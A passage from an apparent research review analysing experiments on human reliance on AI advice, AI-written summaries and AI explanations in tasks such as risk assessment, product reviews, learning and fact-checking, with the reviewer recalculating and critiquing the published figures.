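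Estimating first also reduced a racial disparity in the model's influence. When the model's estimate was higher than people's own, it influenced their estimates for Black defendants more than those for white defendants. On a measure much like the weight of advice, this gap was 0.38 when people saw everything together and 0.07 when they estimated first. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Green and Chen measured influence from each person's own first estimate in one group and from other people's average in the other. But the disparity was also smaller on a second measure, which avoids this problem. Compared with the model, people overestimated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones by 2.3 percentage points when they saw everything together and by 0.6 when they estimated first.

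### A null result and its reanalysis

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, ran a similar experiment and found that people performed almost identically whether or not they made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's risk estimate. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk read short descriptions of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years. Some saw the estimate alongside the description. Others predicted first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer.

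The experiment also found no sign of anchoring on the algorithm's estimate. People who predicted first ended up significantly closer to that estimate than people who saw it from the start. Being asked to answer again right after seeing a new number may prompt people to use it. The same number may be easier to ignore when it appears next to a description, especially for people in a hurry, and half of the assessments took about 10 seconds or less.

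After seeing the algorithm's estimate, people moved their own risk estimates substantially towards it but seldom changed their yes-or-no prediction. In an experiment that recorded only the yes-or-no answers, the advice could have appeared to have little influence.

Guo and colleagues dispute the null result. They reanalysed the data with their method for measuring reliance, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker. The best performance possible with the available information differed between the two groups, so similar scores did not mean both had used the algorithm equally well. They found that people who predicted first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, for both the risk estimates and the yes-or-no predictions.

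This can be true even though those people also ended up closer to the algorithm. Fogliato and colleagues report that people performed worse than the algorithm on every measure, so many of them could have gained by following it more. Read this way, the reanalysis is consistent with Green and Chen. Committing to a judgement first may have helped people use the advice better by leading them to give it more weight, at least when the algorithm was the better forecaster.

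### Artificial errors and lay judges

In the Agudo and Buçinca experiments, the researchers fixed the AI's error rate at 33% and 25%, respectively, and chose which cases it got wrong. Those errors were unusually easy to catch. In the courtroom cases, the AI's errors contradicted nearly all the testimony. In the meal task, people without AI did slightly better on the questions the AI got wrong than on the others.

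Real AI systems may fail on the cases that people also find hard. A person who judges such a case first may well get it wrong, and then has little reason to doubt the AI's mistaken answer. Suppose the migraine researcher and the AI both overlook the same flaw in the largest trial. Writing down her verdict first will not reveal the flaw, and she may become more confident when the AI agrees with her. Experiments with artificial errors therefore probably overstate how much a person's own judgement can protect against wrong advice.

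All the participants described so far were lay people with little at stake. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which professionals and lay people used such systems in similar ways, but professionals may respond differently when they judge first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), for example, veterinary radiologists who first gave a provisional diagnosis were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

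Working conditions also affect how readily people disagree with an AI. Agudo and colleagues modelled their confirm-or-modify screen on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They cite figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. In the first courtroom experiment, only 16.7% of participants ended up with the AI's wrong verdict. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all cases and the second covers only an obvious error. But officials also need a second person to approve any change to a RisCanvi estimate, while participants in the experiment could disagree with one click.

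The sources in these experiments were also very short: a handful of statements, a photograph or a few facts about a person. Everyone could take them in within about a minute. The advice was usually a verdict or a number. A researcher with twenty papers to read could skip far more after an AI has told her the answer. Committing to a verdict before seeing the AI's answer might therefore help her more than it helped these participants, because she would have to read enough of the papers to reach one. None of the experiments with lay people can measure that benefit, since they gave participants almost nothing to skip.

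## AI summaries read before their sources, or instead of them

A summary, unlike a verdict, tells a reader what the source supposedly contains, so she can form an opinion without opening it. Wang and colleagues studied people who read both the summary and the sources. They modelled their experiment on Amazon, which puts an AI-written paragraph beginning "Customers say" before its customer reviews.

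The participants lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. They were randomly assigned to read either the summary or the four reviews first, and the order stayed the same for all four products. They rated their attitude (how they felt about the product) and purchase intent (how likely they were to buy it) on five-point scales, first after the seller's description and again after each text.

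Every summary existed in a positive and a negative version, and so did every set of reviews. Each participant saw all four combinations, so the summary and the reviews agreed about two products and contradicted each other about the other two. Wang and colleagues measured influence like this:

movement towards a text = (rating after it − rating before it) × (+1 if the text is positive, −1 if it is negative)

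Someone who drops from 4 to 2 after a negative summary has moved two points towards it. On average, people moved about 0.6 points towards the summary on both scales. The next table, calculated from the published coefficients, breaks this down for someone whose rating before the summary was average.

| Movement towards the summary | Attitude, summary read first | Attitude, summary read after the reviews | Purchase intent, summary read first | Purchase intent, summary read after the reviews |
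|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of the order effect comes from negative summaries. Reading a negative summary before the reviews increased its effect on attitude by almost 0.9 points, compared with about 0.1 points for a positive summary.

That may partly be an artefact of the scale. Sellers write descriptions to make products sound good, and someone who rates the camera 4 after reading one can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three. Half of the review sets were negative, so people who had already read reviews probably gave lower ratings on average, which left less room to fall. The statistical model adjusts for the previous rating, but it makes the same adjustment for positive and negative summaries, so it can't account for a high rating having more room to fall than to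 rise.

### What the order coefficient measures

Wang and colleagues predicted, before collecting data, that final judgements would align more with whichever text came first. They report that the data support this prediction, citing order coefficients of 0.250 for attitude and 0.221 for purchase intent.

These coefficients pool movement towards the summaries with movement towards the reviews, and they compare people who read the summary first with people who read the reviews first. If each kind of text had moved people half a point further when it came first, the pooled movement would have been the same in both groups and the coefficient would have been zero. The test would therefore have missed the pattern that the researchers predicted. A positive coefficient means that coming first increased the influence of the summaries more than that of the reviews.

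Coming first seems not to have helped the reviews at all. For summaries alone, the order coefficient is 0.503 for attitude and 0.442 for purchase intent, about twice the pooled figures, which implies a coefficient of roughly zero for the reviews. When Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of text directly, they also found that reviews moved people equally in either position, while summaries moved them much more when they came first. The researchers had not committed to this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

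Anchoring is one explanation, but a reader could behave this way without it. Someone who has just read that a leash broke after a month learns little from a summary saying that customers find it poorly made. If she reads the summary first, the reviews still add details, such as how the leash broke and how heavy the dog was. The summary should therefore change her opinion less when she reads it second than the reviews would, because more of it repeats what she already knows.

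This explanation also has a weakness. Participants had read only four reviews, and Amazon's summaries draw on many customers, so anyone who took the summary at face value should have treated it as new evidence, even after reading the reviews. People may have ignored that evidence because they didn't trust the AI, as one participant suggested by writing, "I listen to people over AI."

### Where people ended up

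A change in someone's rating after reading one text may not last until their final opinion. A negative summary might lower the rating by a point and a half, and good reviews might then restore it completely. In that case, reading the summary first would have had a large effect in the middle of the experiment and none at the end.

Wang and colleagues worded their prediction in terms of final judgements but tested it on the movements, and they do not report whether final ratings differed between the two orders. Their coefficients do allow a rough estimate. For attitudes towards products on which the summary and the reviews disagreed, they imply approximately the following:

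- Summary first: people move 0.9 points towards the summary and then 1.7 points towards the reviews, so they end up 0.8 points on the reviews' side of where they started.
- Reviews first: people move 1.1 points towards the reviews and then 0.5 points towards the summary, so they end up 0.6 points on the reviews' side.

On this estimate, people who read the summary first ended up no closer to it, and possibly slightly further away. The figures for purchase intent are in the same direction.

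The estimate assumes that the two groups were equally large and that a disagreement between the texts affects people only once they have read both. It also leaves out the model's adjustments for earlier ratings. Small errors in these assumptions could account for the 0.2-point difference, so the difference isn't evidence that reading the summary first protects people from its influence. But the published results give no good reason to think the summary's early advantage lasted after people read the reviews.

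Wang and colleagues say the reviews can displace an anchor set by the summary. If they are right, reading a summary first does lasting harm mainly to people who don't go on to read the source.

### How the summaries were made

Everyone in this experiment went on from the summary to the reviews, because the survey showed them the reviews and asked for another rating. The reviews also took only a minute or two to read. If there had been two hundred, a participant who already knew the summary's verdict could have read selectively, and the reviews might not have corrected it.

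The contradictions were also unusually blatant. Wang and colleagues took Amazon's real summaries and reversed the judgements in them, so the camera's autofocus is fast and its menu system smooth in the positive version, but slow and clunky in the negative one. Changing only the verdict is a good way to isolate its effect. But a real summary is more likely to mislead by leaving something out or by making a rare complaint sound common. Someone who reads glowing reviews after a scathing summary can see that something is wrong, but she is much less likely to notice that a summary left out a safety problem if the four reviews she reads don't mention it either.

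Even so, most participants were satisfied with the information they had, despite the contradictions. They could say whether they had everything they needed, and the researchers sorted the answers by hand. The share who were satisfied was 89.3% when the texts agreed and 80.6% when they contradicted each other. Those who wanted more information often asked for what they hadn't seen, such as negative reviews after a positive set or the distribution of star ratings.

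When the summaries and reviews contradicted each other, people tended to side with the reviews. Their attitude stayed the same after reading the reviews in 43.2% of cases when the texts agreed, but in only 22.5% when they disagreed. Disagreement made much less difference after reading the summaries, when attitudes stayed the same in 55.0% of cases with agreement and 46.2% without. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would follow the summary in a conflict.

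The study doesn't establish that people generally give more weight to sources than to summaries, because the two were not equally strong. One negative review of the leash is by a customer whose dog ran into a pole and hurt its eye, while the matching summary says that people find the leash cheap and that it stops retracting after 20 days. The positive reviews were not uniformly positive either. One review of the leash, taken from the four- and five-star ratings, warns that it barely lasted three days with a 45-pound dog. The participants saw the text of the reviews but not the stars.

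### Influence that people don't report

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the reviews most helpful by a wide margin, with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary. The summary had influenced people more than the reviews in about 27–28% of cases, but people ranked it above the reviews in only 15.6%.

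Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. They report that in about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had moved them more, and that they made the reverse mistake in about 5%. If this is correct, warning labels on AI summaries may do little good, because the summaries influenced these readers even though they were already sceptical.

The counts are hard to reconcile, though. If people ranked the summary higher in 15.6% of cases and were wrong in about 5%, they were right in roughly 10%. Adding the 28% in which they wrongly ranked the reviews higher gives about 38% of cases in which the summary had more influence, rather than 27–28%. The way ties were counted might explain the gap, since neither text had more influence when neither changed a rating or both changed it by the same amount.

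Helpfulness also differs from influence. A reader might know that the summary put her off the changing table and still find the reviews more helpful, because they explained what was wrong with the drawers. And the measure counts a change as influence only if it goes in the direction the researchers had assigned to the text. If the supposedly positive reviews of the leash lowered someone's rating, they scored below a summary that left her rating unchanged.

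Within a single product, people had some idea of what had changed their ratings. Better ranks went with larger rating changes for both summaries and reviews, although the correlations were modest (between 0.22 and 0.25 in size). The result is a reason not to rely on people's own reports of how AI summaries affect them, but showing that they were unaware of the effect would require a direct question, such as which text had changed their rating most.

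### Learning from the summary alone

Many people who read an AI summary never go on to read its sources. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web links. In most of the experiments, they then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

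*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments comparing the two. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden and researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT for as long as they liked. In the experiments, people who used AI summaries spent less time learning and thought they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, wrote less of it, and felt less that it was their own. Their texts were more alike than those of people who had used web links.

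Other participants read the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice based on AI summaries less informative and less helpful, and were less inclined to follow it.

Melumad and Yun tested whether Google users learned more deeply than ChatGPT users only because they came across more information. In this experiment, 1,979 people could each enter one query. Whatever they typed, they all received the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. Those who got the summary still developed shallower knowledge. In another experiment, about healthier living, everyone used Google, but some learned from its standard results and others from its AI Overview, the summary that Google generates in response to a search. The AI Overview group also developed shallower knowledge, so the effect isn't specific to ChatGPT.

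*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) attributes the difference to effort. People who use web links learn by choosing what to open, interpreting it and putting it together themselves, which is work that a summary does for them.

The experiments also fit a simpler explanation. People who read summaries spent less time on the topic, so they can be expected to learn less about it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to make both groups study for the same amount of time. If the gap in learning disappeared, summaries would be no worse per minute than links, and the problem would be that people stop too soon, which would be easier to fix.

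Melumad and Hedrih infer "shallower knowledge" from what people said about their own learning and from the quality of the advice they wrote. Neither is a test of what those people knew. Someone can write three dull sentences about tomatoes because she knows nothing more, or because she is being paid the same whatever she writes. The AI summaries may also have encouraged brief answers, since a person who has just read a neat list of tips might see little point in rephrasing it at length.

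The measures of originality also need careful interpretation. If twenty people independently conclude that vegetables need sun and drainage, their advice will be alike and correct. Originality matters less to a single gardener than whether the plants survive, but it is clearly valuable in a group that pools its findings, because people who all read the same summary will tend to miss the same things.

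Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that people with a personal stake might behave differently. Later experiments in the series partly address this, since the results held for topics that mattered to the participants. Melumad's account gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and in samples this large a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice.

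### Adding links to the summary

Putting links to the sources next to an AI summary may not be enough to make people read them. Melumad and Yun tested a version of ChatGPT that supplied live web links with its answers, and people who used it still reported shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google. According to Melumad, once they had the summary, they were not motivated to look any deeper.

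This is the clearest evidence in the series for distinguishing access to a source from opening it. The links gave people access to the sources, but people could finish the task without opening them. Everyday searches show a similar tendency. UCLA Anderson Review reports that users ended their session on 26% of searches with an AI summary and 16% of those without one. An experiment described by ProMarket suggests that summaries reduce clicks to websites mainly when they appear at the top of the page.

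In the Amazon experiment, people who had read a summary went on to read the reviews because the next screen showed them, and the reviews changed their minds. In the experiment with links, people had to choose to read on, and mostly didn't. Together, the results suggest that a summary's effect on whether people read further matters more than its effect on their opinion of a source they have read. But the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so a single experiment should test this directly, giving one group a summary with the source on the next screen and another group the same summary with the source behind a link.

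Melumad and Hedrih describe no experiment in which people studied the web pages first and then read a summary. The experiments support reading sources over reading only a summary, but they can't show whether reading a summary afterwards would help, for example by filling gaps, or weaken what people had worked out for themselves.

### What a summary leaves out

Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, which removed one of the main dangers of relying on summaries, that a summary may not match its source. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the psychological effects of AI, cites work by Peters and Chin-Yee showing that language models tend to make broader claims in their summaries than the original text supports.

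Suppose the twenty migraine trials enrolled adults with frequent attacks and followed them for twelve weeks. "The drug reduced attacks in adults with frequent migraines over twelve weeks" is a fair summary. "The drug prevents migraines" also covers children, people with rare attacks and the years after week twelve, none of which the trials studied. The second sentence is as fluent as the first and easier to remember. The migraine researcher can see that it goes too far if she has read the papers, but not from the summary alone.

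An error like this can survive a reading of the sources, unlike the reversed summaries of the camera. Reviews that praised the autofocus contradicted a summary that called it slow, but twenty trials in adults don't contradict the broader claim, even though they don't support it. A researcher who reads the summary first and then skims the papers for confirmation will find that most of them contain results that agree with it. Overgeneralised summaries would therefore be a much harder test of whether reading the source afterwards corrects a first impression.

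Al-Refai and colleagues also report an experiment on reading comprehension by Etkin and colleagues (2025). People who were already good at understanding texts understood them less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Etkin and colleagues suggest that the summaries left out details needed for a good understanding.

That explanation would explain why skilled readers do worse with summaries. People who can follow a long argument and remember its qualifications lose the most when a summary leaves those qualifications out. The finding may not apply to weaker readers, who may not get those details from the original either. It also matters which details are missing. A question about something the summary omitted will always favour people who read the full text, but the migraine researcher loses nothing by missing that detail if her decision doesn't depend on it.

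Summaries can also misrepresent the balance between sides even when each point is accurate. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues (2026) on social media discussions, in which AI summaries led people to see polarised threads as balanced. A summary that gives one sentence to each side doesn't show whether the sides are of equal size. In the migraine case, "some trials found a benefit and others did not" could describe ten trials against ten or nineteen against one. Including the numbers would make this clear, but numbers can also sway readers. In the same experiment, displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed made people conform more to the majority view.

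### Null and favourable results

*Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* describes a randomised crossover trial in which each student used both the chatbot and conventional materials. Students found the chatbot much easier to use, were more satisfied with it, and rated the quality of its information higher. Measures of critical thinking and of how deeply students engaged with the content did not improve significantly.

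The paper treats this as a trade-off between speed and depth, and the students' comments support it. One said that the chatbot was good for specific questions but couldn't "show how everything is related". But the lack of a significant improvement doesn't show that students learned less with the chatbot. If they learned about as much with less trouble, many of them would call that a success. A non-significant result can't establish that the two were equal either, so the trial leaves open whether the chatbot reduces the depth of students' understanding.

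Students' impressions are a poor guide to how much they have learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than a control group that studied in traditional ways, but did worse on a test. It also describes an experiment in which people researched a question online with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users found the research less taxing, while the search users appeared to go into more depth. In the advice-writing experiments, people who used AI summaries felt that they had learned less, and other evidence supported this. But the undergraduates' test results show that such feelings can be misleading, so they can't replace a test.

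Al-Refai and colleagues also review more favourable findings, including a study in which ChatGPT's simplified versions of texts improved students' reading comprehension. A simplified text, like a summary, is an altered version of the source, so this result weighs directly against the one on skilled readers. Both results can hold if the original texts were too hard for the students but not for the skilled readers. This kind of AI help may narrow the gap between weak and strong readers by improving weak readers' comprehension and, if strong readers use it too, reducing theirs.

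Students also benefit from uses of AI that leave the reading to them. The survey cites research in which people who practised with AI-generated questions retained 89% of the material, compared with 73% for those who did not. Another study it cites associated such questions with higher exam scores. Answering a question makes a student recall what she read, whereas a summary lets her avoid reading it. An AI system can produce either from the same document, so evidence against summaries does not extend to studying with AI in general.

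Some readers also don't have the choice that these experiments offer. The survey describes students with visual and hearing impairments who often use ChatGPT to summarise texts and deal with difficult language. If a student would otherwise give up on the text, the summary should be compared with reading nothing. The same is true for most people with most documents. The migraine researcher may read twenty papers on her main question, but she won't read twenty on every side issue.

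Melumad recommends AI for quick factual answers but advises against relying on it alone for deep knowledge of a field. Wang and colleagues cite a similar idea about shopping, that people need concise information while they narrow down the options and individual reviews when they make the final choice. This is sensible, but narrowing down the options is also a decision. A shopper who rejects a camera because of a negative summary won't read the reviews that might have changed her mind. In the Amazon experiment, negative summaries read first had the largest effect of any, even though everyone had to keep reading. If the migraine researcher uses summaries to decide which papers to read, a misleading one could lead her to discard the best trial, and she won't discover the mistake however carefully she reads the rest.

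## Fact-checking with original passages or AI explanations

People also use AI to check a single claim, such as a statistic in a friend's post. Such a claim is usually true or false, so experimenters can measure whether people who read the source are right more often than people who read the AI's account of it.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared original passages with explanations from GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. They recruited 80 people on Prolific, and each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

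There were five groups of 16 people, who saw the following:

- the claim alone
- the claim and ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had ranked as most relevant
- the claim and an explanation, a short paragraph in which GPT-3.5 gave a verdict and its reasons
- the claim and two explanations by GPT-3.5, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false
- the claim, the ten passages and the ordinary explanation, with citations to the passages

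GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten passages, so the experiment compares sources with an AI's analysis of them. The verdicts in the ordinary explanations were right for 78% of the claims.

| Accuracy | All claims | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanations | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
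| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The last two columns sort the claims by the verdict in the ordinary explanation, even for groups that never saw it. The overall figures for the last two groups come from the formula for overall accuracy, with p = 0.78.

People's overall accuracy was almost the same with passages and explanations, but they took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with explanations. At those speeds, someone could check about 24 claims an hour with passages and get 17 right, or 59 with explanations and get 44 right. They would also get 15 claims wrong with explanations, compared with 6 with passages.

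When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had nothing to read. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they seldom noticed a problem. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted it.

Giving people the passages as well as the explanation didn't solve this. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently didn't skip the passages, but they were right only 43% of the time when the AI was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that an explanation offers no benefit to people who already have the passages. In their table, however, the combination has the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right far more often than wrong. With only 16 people per group, both the 8-point gain over passages alone and the 11-point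 loss could easily be chance. Accepting every AI verdict without reading anything would have scored 78%, and no group did better.

### What the passages left out

The search program selected the ten passages from Wikipedia, and for 81.5% of the claims they contained every sentence a reader needed to judge the claim. For the rest, a reader could study all ten and still have to guess. People with the passages did much worse on these claims, so their 73% score partly reflects the search program's failures. With the full articles, they might have done better but taken longer.

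The AI was also less accurate when evidence was missing, correctly judging 80.4% of the claims with complete evidence and 67.6% of the others. In a set of 200 claims, those rates work out at about 44 errors, 32 of them on claims with complete evidence. So for almost three-quarters of the AI's errors, the passages contained enough to show that it was wrong. Yet on the claims the AI got wrong, people who read the passages were right only 54% of the time, not much more than the 49% for people who saw only the claim.

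Participants probably skimmed the passages, perhaps with the help of the keywords that the interface highlighted. The passages averaged 188 words each, or nearly 1,900 words per claim. Reading them all in 2.53 minutes would have required a speed of more than 700 words a minute, far faster than people normally read. The experiment therefore compares AI explanations with a hurried look at an incomplete source, and a careful reader with the whole source could have a larger advantage.

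### Arguments for both sides

The two-sided explanations worked like a one-round debate. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims the ordinary explanation got wrong, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. Both changes were statistically significant. Cognitive forcing seemed to involve a similar trade-off in the meal experiment.

People in this group had no single verdict to copy. In 41.8% of the reasons they gave for their decisions, they compared how convincing the two arguments were. In another 26.9%, both arguments led to the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side.

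A convincing argument can still contain an invented fact. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins. The argument against the claim gave his true rank, fifth, while the argument for it repeated the false rank and cited Wikipedia. A reader who sees only these two arguments cannot tell which rank is made up and needs the right passage to check.

The two-sided explanations may protect people from a misleading verdict, but they were no better than the passages themselves. People who read both arguments scored 2 points higher than people who read the passages when the ordinary explanation was wrong, and 6 points lower when it was right.

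### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether people do better with passages or explanations depends on p, the share of claims that the AI gets right. With the figures from this experiment, overall accuracy is

- with passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)
- with explanations: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

Explanations gain 8 points when the AI is right and lose 19 when it is wrong. The two are equal when

0.08p = 0.19(1 − p), so p = 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70%

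GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, and at that accuracy explanations lead passages by 2 points. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, passages would lead by 3 points, and if it were right 90% of the time, explanations would lead by 5.

The 70% break-even is a rough figure. GPT-3.5 was wrong about roughly four of each person's 20 claims, so each group's accuracy in those cases rests on about 70 judgements. Based on the published spreads, the true loss could be anywhere from 2 to 36 points, and the true gain could be as high as 18 points, or there may be no gain. The break-even would be 56% with a loss of 10 points and a gain of 8, and 86% with a loss of 19 and a gain of 3.

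### Why the break-even doesn't carry over to stronger models

Newer models are much more accurate than GPT-3.5. For a model that is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), the formula puts explanations ahead by almost 7 points, but this assumes that people would catch the model's errors as often as they caught GPT-3.5's.

Many of GPT-3.5's errors were easy to spot. When people who had only the explanation overruled a wrong verdict, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx, so a reader could see the mistake without knowing anything about Hughes.

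A stronger model probably makes fewer slips like this, so a larger share of its remaining errors will come with explanations that make sense. If readers caught none of those errors, their accuracy on the affected claims would fall from 35% to 0, and the break-even would rise to 0.54/0.62, or 87%.

People in the passages group never saw the AI, so they would still get 73% of these claims right even if the model were better. But putting p = 0.95 into the formula also raises their score to 78%, as if the claims had become easier. A stronger model would correctly judge some of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and the claims it still got wrong might also be hard for people with the passages.

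A better calculation keeps the passage readers at 73%. Explanation readers draw level with them when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.73

That gives a break-even accuracy for the model of about 73%, or 84% if readers catch none of its errors. With a model that is right 95% of the time, even readers who caught no errors would score about 83%, better on average than with the passages, provided that they still accepted 87% of its correct verdicts.

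This may be good enough for someone who just wants a quick answer, but it doesn't help someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because a reader who sees only a coherent explanation may have nothing to check it against. Si and colleagues suggest showing the explanation when the AI is probably right and the passages when it is probably wrong, but that requires reliably estimating when the AI is likely to fail.

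### Contradictions and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied contradictions in the output of GPT-4o, a later model. They asked 308 people in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people who tried each question got it right. Participants always saw an answer from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right half of the time. Some answers came with an explanation from GPT-4o, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

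| What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of them there. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent.

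This supports the worry about stronger models, but it isn't a clean test because the contradictions arose naturally in the explanations for three questions, and those questions may have been easier. Even with contradictions, people accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

An explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. By contrast, links without an explanation raised accuracy by 6 points when the AI was right and by 10 when it was wrong, so they seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

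When people were given links, they opened at least one in only about a quarter of cases. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any and 19.5% for those who had no links. This suggests that links help mainly when people use them, but people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

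Even among people who clicked a link, 63% gave the wrong answer when the AI was wrong, although the linked pages were generally accurate and relevant. After opening a page, a reader still has to find the passage that answers the question and trust it over the fluent AI answer she has already read.

Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. On these averages, adding the explanation improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would be about 74% accurate with explanations and links, and 69% with links alone. Kim and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they warn that links alone can lead to lower overall accuracy when an AI is much more accurate than its users.

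The scores in the last column are low partly because the researchers selected questions that people tend to get wrong and prompted GPT-4o to argue for the wrong answer. When the AI's answer was shown alone, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it was wrong and 67.2% if it was right, so the wrong answers must have seemed more plausible. People would probably catch some errors more easily in everyday use.

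### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the sources easier to reach by letting participants open them without leaving the page. The 208 participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and they assessed eight real claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, the screen showed the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, next to two boxes that opened the documents the AI had used.

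One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. Another also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The AI, a mid-sized open model called Qwen2.5-14B, was wrong about half of the claims. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use its verdict or do more research.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
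|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

People who received an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, but they were not significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict. The gap between the second and third rows, a rough measure of how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, was between 37 and 39 points in every group.

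The explanations may have replaced some of the reading without doing much harm because they quoted or summarised the relevant parts of the documents, and a reader who found something odd could open the document and check. Some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way. Overall, participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information on the screen.

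Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to evidence. This fits the data, but the experiment can't show that access to evidence prevented overreliance, because every group had it. It also can't show whether reading the evidence first would have helped, since everyone saw the AI's verdict before they could open a document. The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a modest one.

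Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so the experiment measured whether they were willing to rely on the AI, and did not test whether they could work out the truth. Someone who always asked for more research would never rely on a wrong verdict, but would never settle a claim either.

In a small pilot, Warren and colleagues had asked people whether the claims were true or false, with no time limit. After three sessions, they noticed that people often concentrated on the evidence and neglected the AI's output, so they introduced the new question and the time limit to draw attention back to the AI. Three sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that people will sometimes turn to a source without encouragement if it is short, close at hand and enough to answer the question.

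Participants who read the evidence sometimes judged it poorly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants tried to guess how reliable each document was from its language and format. Some took statistics as a sign of credibility, although they didn't know where the numbers came from.

### Why explanations did more harm in one experiment

Explanations seem much more dangerous in the experiment by Si and colleagues than in the one by Warren and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from what the groups without an explanation saw. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people given the Wikipedia passages saw no AI verdict. In the other two experiments, everyone saw the AI's answer, so an explanation could only add to that answer's influence.

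Measured that way, the two experiments had similar results. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong answer increased agreement with it by 4.6 points. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, explaining the verdict increased the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points, while explaining the uncertainty reduced it by 3.4 points. The result that was not statistically significant is therefore compatible with the one from the larger study, although the tasks were too different for the similarity to prove much.

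The 19-point loss in the Wikipedia experiment combines two changes. Compared with the passages group, people in the explanation group had an AI verdict with reasons, and they had lost the passages. The group with both makes it possible to separate these, at least roughly, for the claims the AI got wrong:

- Passages alone: 54% correct
- Passages and explanation: 43% correct, a loss of 11 points from adding the AI's verdict and reasons
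- Explanation alone: 35% correct, a loss of another 8 points from removing the passages

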